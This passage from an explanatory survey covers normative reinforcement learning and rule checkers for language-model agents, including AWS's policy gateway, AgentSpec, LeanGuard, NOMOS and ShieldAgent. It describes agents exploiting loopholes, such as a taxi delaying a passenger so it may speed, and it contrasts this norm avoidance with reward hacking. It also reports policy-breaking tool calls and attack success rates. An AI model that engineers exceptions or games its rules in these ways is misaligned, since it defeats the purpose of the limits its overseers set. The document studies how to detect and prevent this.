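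### Whether Pac-Man sought out the traps

The number of violations also rose, although both norm bases forbid eating the first ghost as strictly as the vegan norm base does. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the extra points Pac-Man earned by eating ghosts when permitted. In their account, these points influenced the learner, so Pac-Man more often ended up in places where he could not avoid eating a ghost.

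The extra points could have drawn Pac-Man into traps only if the policy was still learning during the test games. Until Pac-Man eats his first ghost, all three norm bases forbid the same moves, so an agent with a fixed policy should reach its first violation equally often under each. The article describes agents that trained on 250 games and then played 1000 test games, but it doesn't say that learning continued. In 2024, Neufeld described the supervisor as checking an agent that is already trained and cannot learn to avoid situations where compliance is impossible.

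The rise may also be due to chance. If the true rate were the same under all three norm bases, a gap this large between the vegan count and the other two would appear about one time in eight. The experiment therefore shows that Pac-Man uses a permission once he has it, but it does not show that he breaks the norm to get it.

But an agent that does learn under such a norm base could have a good reason to break the norm. Suppose it loses 300 points per violation and gains 200 per ghost eaten. Under the vegan norm, it loses 100 points overall for each ghost it eats, so it leaves them alone. Under all-or-nothing, it loses the 300 points only once and can eat four ghosts for 800, a net gain of 500. Neufeld and colleagues suggest preventing the agent from collecting rewards that result from a violation. If this covered only the forbidden ghost, the three permitted ones would still earn the agent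 600 points, twice the penalty.

### The late taxi and the orange ghost

The evidence from the taxi is clearer, because it learned with the exception in place. In Taxi-B, the taxi loses no points for steps before pick-up, then loses 1 point for each slow step and 0.5 for each fast one. The norms forbid driving fast, but a taxi that has a passenger in the evening counts as late and may drive fast. The taxi therefore leaves its passenger waiting until evening, which begins after 15 of the 60 time steps.

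The taxi apparently kept the passenger waiting to save only 4.5 points. Picking up the passenger at the parking spot and delivering them earns 145 points, and the taxi's total was 140.5, so it lost 4.5 points on the ride. That is consistent with nine fast steps. Nine slow steps would have taken off 9 points.

In another example from Alcaraz, Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except that he may eat an orange ghost next to him to protect himself. A ghost is worth 200 points, so a learning agent would benefit from staying close to orange ghosts. Alcaraz attributes this exception to Neufeld and colleagues, but none of their 2022 norm bases contains it, so it is best treated as a thought experiment.

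The original supervisor would only partly prevent this. Under its range rule, a move that ends one step from a scared ghost counts as eating it, so Pac-Man could not walk up to an orange ghost. But he could stop in a corridor two cells away and let the ghost come to him. Stopping there complies with the norms, and the exception applies once the ghost is next to him.

### What counts as norm avoidance

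*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent follows the formal rules but uses a loophole to get around their purpose. People also did this during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose partly because dog owners could go outside for walks. Adopting a dog for that reason was norm avoidance, while people who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, used the exception legitimately.

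Alcaraz's formal definition distinguishes acting against a norm from violating it. A taxi that drives fast always acts against the speed limit, but it violates the limit only while the limit is in force. The agent receives two signals for each norm at every step. C is −1 if the agent acts against the norm, and D is −1 if the norm is suspended. Otherwise they are 0. The violation signal is then:

V = min(0, C − D)

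If the taxi speeds while the limit is in force, C is −1, D is 0 and V is −1. If it speeds while late, C and D are both −1 and V is 0. An agent that learns only from V therefore has no reason to avoid making itself late.

Norm avoidance means acting against a suspended norm without one of two excuses:

- **Outside cause:** something other than the agent suspended the norm, and the agent cannot reach its goal in a way that respects the norm.
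- **Another goal:** the agent suspended the norm while pursuing another goal by compliant means, and it could not have reached that goal without suspending the norm.

As printed, the definition requires both excuses. A car that drives on the pavement to get past a blocked road when there is no other route would then count as misbehaving. Alcaraz treats that as correct behaviour, so the definition must be meant to require only one excuse.

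Alcaraz does not propose holding people to this standard. People can lie about their reasons, and a law against adopting dogs during a lockdown would also stop genuine dog lovers. Alcaraz argues that artificial agents have no such rights and should behave ideally as well as permissibly. But an agent usually works for someone, and a taxi company might reasonably object if its automated taxis had to give up exceptions that human drivers use.

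### When the agent is responsible

To apply the definition, the agent needs to know whether it suspended the norm itself. It learns a value Q_D(s, a, n), which estimates whether norm n will be suspended if the agent takes action a in state s. The value is 0 if the norm will stay in force and −1 if it will certainly be suspended. The agent is responsible for suspending the norm if some other action x was available with

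Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

The agent could have done something that made the suspension less likely. It remembers this, so it remains responsible at later steps.

Ordinary Q-values add up signals over time, so a long drive under a suspended norm would get a worse value than a short one. The agent would then count as responsible merely for taking the longer route. Alcaraz therefore has the agent learn the worst single signal along the path instead of the sum.

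This test considers only the effects of an action, so it may also flag ordinary uses of an exception. A taxi in service may stop on the road if there is no parking nearby. If it drives from a car park to a street without parking and drops off its passenger there, it is responsible for suspending the norm against stopping, because it could have stayed at the car park, where the norm was in force. Dropping off the passenger would then seem to count as norm avoidance, although the exception exists to allow such stops.

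A prima facie obligation, such as a promise, still matters when a stronger duty overrides it, but when a true exception applies, there is nothing to make up for. Alcaraz doubts that a program can easily tell the two cases apart without more expert knowledge than these methods use.

### How it differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on an imperfect reward but does badly at what its designers wanted the reward to measure. For example, the merchant who stayed with the bandits to collect points for not cutting down trees never delivered anything. An agent that avoids a norm, by contrast, may do its task very well. The taxi delivers its passenger and earns the maximum score, but it defeats the purpose of the speed limit. An agent could also hack its reward and avoid a norm at the same time.

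The formal definition covers only loopholes that involve a suspended norm. Pac-Man's trick of entering the power pellet's cell together with the ghost fits the broad description of norm avoidance, but no norm was suspended and the supervisor detected no act against a norm. The remedies below would miss this trick because they depend on the same signals.

Alcaraz argues that systems built on explicit norms are especially prone to norm avoidance, because the best behaviour under an abstract norm is hard to predict. An agent that learns from demonstrations should not learn to avoid norms unless the demonstrators do so. This susceptibility is a disadvantage of writing norms down separately, although people can at least inspect a written exception for loopholes.

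### Three orders of priority

Alcaraz's remedies all use lexicographic selection, each with its own choice from these values:

| Value | What the agent prefers |
| --- | --- |
| Q_V | Fewer violations |
| Q_C† | Fewer acts against norms that it suspended itself |
| Q_C‡ | The same, but with an excuse for pursuing another goal |
| Q_G | More goals reached |
| Q_C | Fewer acts against any norm, suspended or not |
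| Q_R | More reward |

The remedies put them in these orders, where ≻ means "comes before":

- **Lex:** Q_V ≻ Q_C† ≻ Q_R
- **Lex-C** (compliant): Q_V ≻ Q_C† ≻ Q_G ≻ Q_C ≻ Q_R
- **Lex-O** (opportunist): Q_V ≻ Q_C‡ ≻ Q_G ≻ Q_C ≻ Q_R

Lex stops the agent from profiting from exceptions that the agent itself created, but not from exceptions with an outside cause. If roadworks block the road and the norms then permit driving on the pavement, a car using Lex will drive on the pavement even if there is a detour, provided that the pavement earns more reward. A car using Lex-C will take the detour, because Lex-C ranks Q_C above reward. If there is no detour, it will still use the pavement instead of staying where it is, because Lex-C ranks goals above Q_C.

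Lex-O adds an excuse for pursuing another goal. It stops counting acts against norms the agent itself suspended if the agent earlier took the best route to some goal, with as few violations as possible and without expecting to exploit a norm it had suspended. As written, this excuse seems to cover every norm, including those unrelated to the goal, so an agent that had legitimately pursued one goal might then be free to exploit other exceptions.

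### A tram that makes itself late

One of Alcaraz's examples is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. It can wait at a stop to collect extra passengers and then speed to make up the time. If it leaves on schedule, it reaches its destination on time without speeding, but with fewer passengers. It could also stay at the stop. The rewards here are invented:

| Option | Q_V | Q_C† | Q_G | Q_C | Q_R |
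| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait, then speed | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 120 |
| Leave on time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Stay at the stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that considered only violations and reward would wait and then speed, because no option violates a norm and this one earns the most. Lex goes through three steps:

1. All three options have a violation value of 0, so they all remain.
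2. Waiting makes the tram late when it could have left on time, so the tram is responsible for suspending the speed limit. Lex removes this option.
3. Leaving on time earns more than staying, so the tram leaves.

Lex-C and Lex-O also remove waiting at the second step, and then prefer leaving on time because it reaches the destination. The excuse does not apply, because the tram has only one goal here and waiting would lead it to act against a norm that it had suspended.

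In a variant with a very busy stop, serving the extra passengers is a goal in itself, so the tram should wait but make up the time by shortening its next stop instead of speeding. All three methods produce this behavior.

### Results on six cases

Alcaraz tested the methods on six such cases. Two involve a smart grid, where an agent may buy energy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. It can deliberately take slightly less, buy cheap energy and store it until prices rise. The table shows which methods chose the behaviour that Alcaraz considers correct:

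| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked road, no detour | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked road, detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smart grid | Take the optimal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smart grid, energy shared with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
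| Tram | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tram, busy stop | Wait, then keep to the limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total correct** | | **1** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

The low score of the reward-maximising policy provides little evidence about norm avoidance. In both smart-grid cases and at the busy stop, that policy openly violates the norm, so it scores low regardless of any exception. A better comparison would be an agent that first minimises violations and then maximises reward, as π-NoCCHIO does, but Alcaraz did not include one.

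Lex-O's lead over Lex-C depends on a single case, in which the agent takes less energy so that it can share some with its neighbours. Doing this also suspends the ban on buying from the national grid. Alcaraz thinks the agent may then buy energy, but recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. If buying were not allowed in this case, Lex-C would get all six cases right and Lex-O only five.

Each case is also a small diagram with a handful of states, one norm and no randomness, and Alcaraz based the cases and the methods on the same distinctions. The cases therefore show that the orderings work as intended, but not that an agent could learn them in a realistic environment. The cases don't include the taxi that waits for evening, the example in which Alcaraz first observed the problem.

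These methods could have particular trouble when outcomes depend on chance. The tram's options all had a violation value of exactly 0, so the agent could go on to consider responsibility. In traffic, each option would carry a slightly different risk of violation, and the agent might choose on that basis alone. Alcaraz suggests a margin of tolerance for such environments, though this would allow some violations or norm avoidance. Responsibility would also be harder to judge, because almost any action could slightly change the probability that a norm will be suspended.

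Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to label the states in which the agent has reached a goal. That is easy for a tram with one destination but harder for a household robot with dozens of tasks. Alcaraz hopes that an algorithm could find the goals but did not test this. Lex needs no labels, but it is the method whose agent drives on the pavement when there is a detour.

None of the three methods handles agents that cooperate. Two trams could each delay the other, so that both are allowed to speed and neither is responsible for suspending its own speed limit.

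People can also close a loophole by changing the norm base. For the tram, they could add a rule that a delay does not count as being behind schedule if the tram chose to wait. Anyone could read that rule, and it requires no estimate of responsibility. But somebody has to notice the loophole first, and a tram that has already learned to wait would need retraining.

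## Written-rule checkers around language-model agents

The Pac-Man and taxi agents choose among a few moves, in worlds whose facts a program can look up. A language-model agent can take a far wider range of actions. It uses a large language model, now commonly trained partly by reinforcement learning, to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a function that issues a refund or cancels a flight. The company running the agent usually puts its policy in the model's instructions and relies on the model to follow it.

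Language-model agents often break the written rules they are given. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a mid-sized open model as an airline's customer-service agent. Of the tool calls that changed a record, 66.3% broke at least one of 16 policy clauses, most often because the customer had not confirmed the change. The figure is 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer may cover several announced changes.

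Several systems therefore place a rule checker between the model and its tools. As in Pac-Man's control loop, one component chooses actions and another checks them, but here the model proposes a tool call first and the checker then allows or refuses it. The checker can't list and filter the options in advance, as Pac-Man's supervisor did, because a tool call can contain any text or amount. The agent can nearly always comply by doing nothing or passing the case to a person, so these checkers don't need to rank forbidden actions.

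### A refund rule, from sentence to log entry

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker of this kind. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules sit outside the agent's code, and a gateway checks every tool request against them. The first version used Cedar, a language for access rights. AWS later added Dogwood, a language whose rules can also refer to earlier events.

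AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through the rules of an imaginary bank. One of them requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. A language model translates the English sentence into code, which amounts to:

- forbid issue_refund when amount > 500, unless request_approval returned "approved" for the same charge in the last 30 minutes

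According to AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, the checker refuses any call that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. The agent therefore also needs permission to issue refunds, which another of the bank's rules grants for amounts up to $2,500 between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC.

Pac-Man's logic follows neither principle. In AWS's system, the exception for approved refunds has to be written into the ban itself, after "unless", because a separate rule permitting them would not override the ban.

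Here is an invented session under these rules, assuming that the agent may always ask for approval:

| Time | Proposed call | What the checker finds | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02 | Request approval for charge 17 | Permitted (the supervisor then approves) | Allow |
| 14:10 | Refund $620 on charge 18 | Over $500, and the only approval is for charge 17 | Refuse |
| 14:12 | Request approval for charge 18 | Permitted (the supervisor then approves) | Allow |
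| 14:15 | Refund $620 on charge 18 | A matching approval from the last 30 minutes | Allow |

LeanGuard, a research system that Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe, keeps a record of each decision. With its kinds of information, the entry for the refusal at 14:10 might read:

- Call: issue_refund, charge 18, $620
- Decision: refuse
- Failed rule: supervisor's approval above $500
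- Evidence: amount 620; no approval for charge 18
- Evaluation errors: none

Unlike Pac-Man's violation reports, this entry records a violation that the agent attempted but did not commit.

The rule has gaps that are easy to miss when it is read in English. The approval request contains the charge number but no amount, so one approval covers, for 30 minutes, a refund of any amount on that charge, including a second refund. LeanGuard avoids this by tying each customer confirmation to one exact call, which the agent can make only once.

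The rule also doesn't apply to refunds of $500 or less, however many there are. In a test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the agent was supposed to refer a request for a $1,200 refund to a person and pay nothing itself. When the refund tool had no limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. With a $500 cap enforced outside the model, no refund above $500 went through, but nine smaller ones did. Dogwood could limit such refunds by adding up payments over a period, but only within a single session.

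### Stop, ask or revise

AgentSpec, an earlier rule language, offers more responses than allowing or refusing. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from an event, some conditions and a response. Their example for a bank transfer is:

- trigger: transfer
- check: the recipient is not a family member
- enforce: ask the user

The conditions are small Python functions, and the program responds only if all of them hold. A rule can apply before an action, after a change in the agent's surroundings, or when the agent finishes. The program can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, carrying out a preset action, or telling the model which rule it broke so that it can revise its plan. Wang and colleagues do not describe a stored log of these decisions.

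Rules were written by hand for three kinds of agent. A simulated household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without the rules, it completed up to 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it completed none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

The results are less clear for an agent that writes and runs code. It received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Most of the 89 unflagged programs came from two categories in which the code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Outside those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs.

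Checking the conditions took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds per task. Asking a user takes much longer. The researchers wrote the rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the high scores are only weak evidence that the rules would catch risks nobody has described.

### A checker with a proof

LeanGuard's rules are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The checker allows a call only if

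(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no error occurred)

Like the formulas behind shields, these rules can refer to time, but they refer to past events. A rule can require that something was true at the previous relevant event, was true at some earlier event, or has been true ever since an earlier event.

Because of the last condition, missing or malformed data leads to a refusal. With Pac-Man's supervisor, a missing fact could let a violation through.

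Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. Lean checks this proof once, when someone builds the policy, so the check doesn't delay any calls. The proof does not show that the rules express what the company meant. It also assumes that the software reports the state of accounts and orders correctly, and that every important call passes through the checker.

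The team tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The agents ran on five Qwen models, all much weaker than the best current ones, and made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something when the checker was off. The checker allowed none by design, because it blocks calls using the same rules that define a violation.

Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the checker, 68.9% when it only refused forbidden calls, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% is small enough to be chance. The hints helped agents meet the missing requirement and then carry out the action, which they did for 9.1% of refused actions, compared with 5.5% without hints.

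Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped, 164 broke no rules except two that the team had made stricter than the benchmark's policy, so they were probably false alarms under that policy.

In a second benchmark, where attackers tried to make agents misuse their tools, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the rules for this test let agents read records but not change them.

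### When a model drafts the rules

NOMOS uses a language model to draft the rules and ordinary code to enforce them. Each rule has an identifier, a type (prohibition or precondition), the tools it covers, a condition from a fixed list, and the policy sentence it came from. When the checker refuses a call, it returns the rule and the policy sentence to the agent. The checker relies only on facts from tool results and the user's messages, not on the agent's own claims.

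The system tests the draft rules for structural defects before using them, and it found defects in 29 of 79 drafts for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. For example, the shop's policy requires agents to authenticate the customer first. The draft rule blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past it. When Yu and colleagues turned the tests off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

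Structural tests can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. The telecom company's policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they request payment. The model drafted the reverse, a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations.

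Another mistake reached the finished checker. The airline prohibits changes to basic-economy flights but allows customers to change cabin. The drafted rule blocked both, and Yu and colleagues identified four wrongful refusals. They had also compared the drafted rules with a handwritten set, which contained the same mistake and agreed with all 228 of the refusals it was tested on.

These are the results on τ²-bench, with violations counted by the handwritten rules:

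| | Airline, no checker | Airline, NOMOS | Shop, no checker | Shop, NOMOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls that change a record | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Each check took about 3 microseconds. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 concerned two clauses for which the model had drafted no rule.

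The differences in tasks completed could be due to chance, but the airline agent became significantly more consistent over repeated attempts. A checker can improve performance by preventing forbidden changes, which may permanently ruin the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports the same effect from a few small handwritten checks.

In a simulated Slack workspace, however, success on ordinary tasks fell sharply, from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules blocked messages to people or channels the user had not named, but many ordinary tasks require the agent to find the recipient by reading.

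Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's 2024 model o1 draft rules for their household robot. They report a precision of 95.56% (nearly all the blocked actions were dangerous) and a recall of 70.96% (the rules missed about three in ten dangerous actions). They also describe 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases caught, which is inconsistent with that recall. Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids with unsafe results, o1 banned all pouring, including watering plants. For the self-driving system, it applied a bad-weather speed limit only to the fast lane.

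Stronger models may make fewer such mistakes, but Yu and colleagues still found defective rules when a frontier model drafted them. AWS's compiler can check that a rule is well formed and refers to real tools, but not that it has the intended meaning. AWS therefore advises customers to compare each rule with the original sentence. They can also run the checker in a mode that, according to AWS, logs its decisions without enforcing them.

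Some sentences cannot be translated. "Act in the customer's best interest" sets no condition on any tool call. An instruction to redact a customer's Social Security number requires an action, but AWS's checker can only allow or refuse actions. Forbidding every other action, as Pac-Man's supervisor did to enforce an obligation, would not force the redaction, because a language-model agent can stop calling tools.

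### When a model judges compliance

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn policy documents into temporal-logic rules. When an agent acts, other model calls examine its history and surroundings to decide whether each condition in the relevant rules is true. Code then checks which rules the action breaks.

The final verdict is a matter of degree. Each rule has a learned weight, and ShieldAgent allows an action if

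P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε

Here P measures how well each option fits the weighted rules, and ε is a threshold the user can adjust. An action can therefore break a written rule and still pass if the rule has little weight. Chen and colleagues chose this design because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing them all strictly could cause many false alarms. With each verdict, ShieldAgent lists the broken rules and gives an explanation.

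On recorded web-agent runs, ShieldAgent gave the right verdict about 91% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. It identified 90.1% of the broken rules and took 31 to 34 seconds per run. Chen and colleagues also tested it alongside a working agent and measured how many of the completed tasks complied with the policy. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

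*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a simpler design, in which a model reads the conversation before each call that would change a record. If the model refuses the call, it suggests a remedy. Yu and colleagues built a similar checker and found that it did not differ significantly from NOMOS in tasks completed, but conversations took an average of 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 for NOMOS. With a weaker model as the judge, the agent became significantly less consistent. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instructs its judging model to accept facts only if tool results confirm them, but the model still has to apply that instruction correctly.

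Yu and colleagues also compared a model's judgments with those of their handwritten rules. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, a sample of 160 calls that deliberately included many violations. The two agreed on only about half. When the model considered just the clauses that the rules covered, there were 77 disagreements:

| Reason for the disagreement | Calls |
| --- | --- |
| The policy could be read in two ways | 43 |
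| The model got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

In four cases, the model treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside the airline's 24-hour cancellation window. The largest group shows that someone still has to interpret the policy when writing its rules in code, in this case by deciding whether one "yes" covers several changes.

### What a deterministic checker guarantees

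A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same call, facts and rules. The systems differ in how far they meet this condition:

| System | Who or what drafts the rules | What decides on a call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | People or a model | Code, though a rule can hand the decision to the user or a model |
| AWS's checker | People or a model | Code, with a model for some checks on text |
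| NOMOS | A model, with automatic tests | Code |
| LeanGuard | A model, with corrections by people | Code, with a proof |
| PolicyGuard | A model, which turns the policy into a checklist | A model |
| ShieldAgent | A model | Models and weighted rules |

When code makes the decision, a forbidden call cannot get through as long as the rules and facts are right. Anyone with the stored facts can also repeat the decision. Sankar and colleagues replayed 7,720 of LeanGuard's decisions and got the same result every time. A model may let a forbidden call through even with the right rules and facts, so the owner has to rely on a measured error rate. These rates are hard to compare across systems because, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out, each system came with its own benchmark.

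A deterministic checker can also be wrong in the same way every time, as with the cabin changes. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which writes its rules as answer set programs, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing the rules on scenarios that other people wrote.

Another weak point is the facts to which the rules are applied, because some exist only as text that has to be interpreted. In LeanGuard's τ²-bench tests, a separate model decided whether the customer had confirmed a change, and its mistakes sometimes created false confirmations. AWS's rule against Social Security numbers in dispute descriptions likewise depends on a detector's confidence score, with a threshold of 0.2. In both cases, code applies the rule exactly, but a model may have got the fact wrong.

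## What separate norms let an auditor see

A rule checker can apply the right rule to a wrong fact, so anyone who investigates a violation needs to see both the rule and the fact. How much they can see depends on where the system keeps its norms and what it stores as it runs. The table compares the main systems, with a simple penalty in the reward as a baseline.

| System | Where the norms are | When the check happens | What an auditor can read | New norm without retraining? | Guarantee | Needed in advance |
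| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty in the reward | Learned Q-values | In training | Point values | No | Usually none | Size of each penalty |
| Original supervisor | Norm base | Before each action | Norm base, violation reports, and every conclusion if logged | Yes | No forbidden action while a compliant one exists | Constitutive norms and accurate current facts |
| Supervisor as teacher | Norm base, then learned values | After each action in training | Norm base and violation values | No | Least expected non-compliance, if the policy is optimal | The same, during training |
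| Answer-set planner | Logic program | Every step or two | Rules and penalties | Yes | None beyond the steps planned | How the surroundings can change |
| Shield | Temporal formulas | At each action | Formulas and abstraction | Yes, with a new shield | No violations, if the abstraction is right | What can happen, without probabilities |
| Ordered restraining bolt | Temporal formulas, then learned values | In training | Formulas, ranking and penalties | Only to switch a learned norm on or off | Fewest expected violations by rank, if the policy is optimal | Apparently a full model, to compute the penalties |
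| π-NoCCHIO | Stakeholders' avatars, then learned values | After each action in training | Avatars, once reconnected | No, apart from the operator's override | None | Each stakeholder's norms and arguments |
| Checkers that run code | Rules outside the model | Before a tool call | Rules and, in LeanGuard, each decision with its evidence | Yes | No forbidden call, if the rules and facts are right | Rules for each tool and reliable data |
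| Checkers that ask a model | Policy text, or rules drafted from it | Before an action | Verdict and explanation | Yes, though ShieldAgent also learns rule weights | None, only a measured error rate | Policy text |

The systems that check a running agent can adopt a new norm without retraining and can record each verdict as they make it. An agent that has learned its norms chooses actions using only numbers. An auditor can still read the norms used in training, but these don't show whether the agent learned them. The Pac-Man agent, for example, ignored a permission to eat the blue ghost.

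Most of the guarantees depend on conditions, some much easier to check than others. The shield for the hot-water tank works if no more than 2 litres per second can flow in, which an engineer can measure. The supervisor's guarantee depends on a correct translation of the norms, which a patient reader can check line by line. The restraining bolt's guarantee requires an optimal policy. To confirm that, an auditor would have to solve the agent's problem independently, so this guarantee is less useful in an audit than it appears.

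Stronger guarantees also tend to require more knowledge. The supervisor needs only the current facts and the constitutive norms, but it guarantees only the next move. A shield's guarantee covers all future moves, but it requires a description of everything that could happen.

### The questions after a violation

Neufeld and colleagues published the stored state from one violation in the vegan games, which they later used to test the duty to stand still. A scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man, and another was around the corner to the north-west. Suppose Pac-Man then ate a ghost and an auditor wants to know why.

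| Question | Answer | Where the auditor finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What were the alternatives? | East, West and Stop | Violation report |
| Which facts did the supervisor use? | The three positions, and that both ghosts were scared | Violation report |
| Which norm applied? | Pac-Man must not eat ghosts | Proof trace |
| Why was West forbidden? | The second ghost was one step from the cell to the west, so moving there counted as eating it | Proof trace |
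| Did the supervisor prefer any option? | No, it returned all three | Violation report |
| Why did Pac-Man choose the action he took? | It had the highest Q-value | Learned policy |
| Why was he between two ghosts? | His earlier moves led there | Full log for the moves, learned policy for the reasons |
| Were the facts right? | | A separate record of the game |

The auditor can replay the report to get the proof trace, the chain of rules that leads from the stored facts to each prohibition.

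The auditor can also change the state. Removing the ghost to the north-west makes West compliant, and removing the ghost to the east makes both East and Stop compliant. So Pac-Man had no compliant action only because both ghosts were there. Neufeld and colleagues instead changed the norms by adding the duty to stand still. An owner could test any proposed norm on past incidents in this way. If the agent had learned its norms, the same test would require training a new agent.

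The supervisor writes its report before the policy chooses an action, so the report lists the options but not the choice. Neufeld and colleagues say that the supervisor can also log the actions the agent takes. The owner could store the Q-values too. This Pac-Man agent computes them from a few weighted features, so an auditor could work out which feature contributed most. That might show that the agent went east because it had learned that scared ghosts are worth points. An agent with a large neural network would have no such short list of features to read.

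A log of violations is useful even when someone has already counted the harm. In the "switch" games, Pac-Man sometimes had permission to eat ghosts, so an auditor couldn't tell from the number eaten which ones were violations. Neufeld and colleagues used the logs to identify them.

### What the log leaves out

Running the prover again can't expose a wrong fact. Suppose a robot's camera mistakes a scared ghost for a dangerous one, and the supervisor allows the robot to move towards it. A second run on the stored facts allows the move again, so the log is consistent even though it misidentifies the ghost. To find the error, an auditor needs evidence that the supervisor did not produce, such as the original camera images.

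A wrong "counts as" rule is harder to find because it can also keep the violation out of the log, as it did at the power pellet. An auditor should therefore compare the log with an independent count of harm, such as complaints, repairs or insurance claims.

Some harms break no norm. Anyone who checked cautious Pac-Man only for violations would have found none, although he rarely won a game.

Violation reports also leave out compliant steps, such as the early moves into a dead end or a taxi's long wait for evening so that it is allowed to drive fast. A log of every step would include the wait, but an auditor would have to notice it and ask what it was for.

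A clear record can also make people trust a bad rule. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) discusses a related design, in which an explicit network of probabilities mediates a language model's reasoning. It warns that this design's orderly, auditable traces may carry more authority in an institution than a language model's bare answer, so a mistake in the network could do more damage. It also asks who draws up the network, with what authority, and how experts settle their disagreements about it. A proof trace has the same weakness, because it identifies the rule that forbade an action but not who wrote or approved that rule. The attack graphs for the taxi do at least assign each argument to a stakeholder.

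### A glass box around a closed system

So far the auditor has been able to see inside the supervisor but not the policy. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) argues that people can hold a system to explicit norms without looking inside it. The paper points out that full transparency is sometimes impossible, too expensive or a threat to privacy. Decisions by people and companies are often opaque too, and society deals with this through audits, contracts and monitoring. The paper's "glass box" is a set of norms about what may go into a system and what may come out.

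Building one takes two stages. In the first, people interpret a value such as fairness as a set of norms, then turn those norms into checkable requirements. Constitutive norms link the value, norms and requirements by defining what counts as fair in a particular context. In the second stage, people or programs observe the system and compare its inputs and outputs with the requirements.

Aler Tubella and colleagues work through a bank's system for deciding on mortgages:

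| Value | Possible norm | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness between bank and customer | Grant the mortgage if payments are below 30% of expected income | Each decision |
| Fairness between customers | Give the same decision to customers in the same five-year age bracket whose incomes differ by at most $100 a month, for loans that differ by at most $5,000 | Decisions compared with one another |
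| Privacy | Use only information that the customer also gives the tax agency | Each input |

Suppose a couple earns $4,000 a month and would pay $1,100 towards a mortgage, which is 27.5% of their income. The first norm obliges the bank to lend. But they are expecting a child and plan to work part-time, which would cut their income to $3,000 and raise the share to almost 37%. If the bank could use this information, the first norm would no longer oblige it to lend. The privacy norm stops the bank from using it, so the bank takes on more risk. The figures are invented, but the dilemma comes from Aler Tubella and colleagues. They claim only that the choice is now written down where customers can dispute it, not that it is the right one.

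The norm about similar customers has a flaw that a careful reader can find. Suppose three people of the same age want the same loan and earn $3,000, $3,100 and $3,200 a month. If the bank lends to the third, it must lend to the second, and therefore also to the first. A large bank has enough customers to extend this chain from high incomes down to very low ones, so it would have to accept or refuse nearly everyone in the age bracket. If a neural network had learned the same idea from old decisions, nobody could find the flaw by reading the network.

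Some of these norms also take much less computation to check than others. A program can check the 30% norm one application at a time. To check a norm that compares applications with one another, a simple program would have to go through about five billion pairs for 100,000 applications. The original supervisor receives one state at a time, so it could not check such a norm without a store of past decisions.

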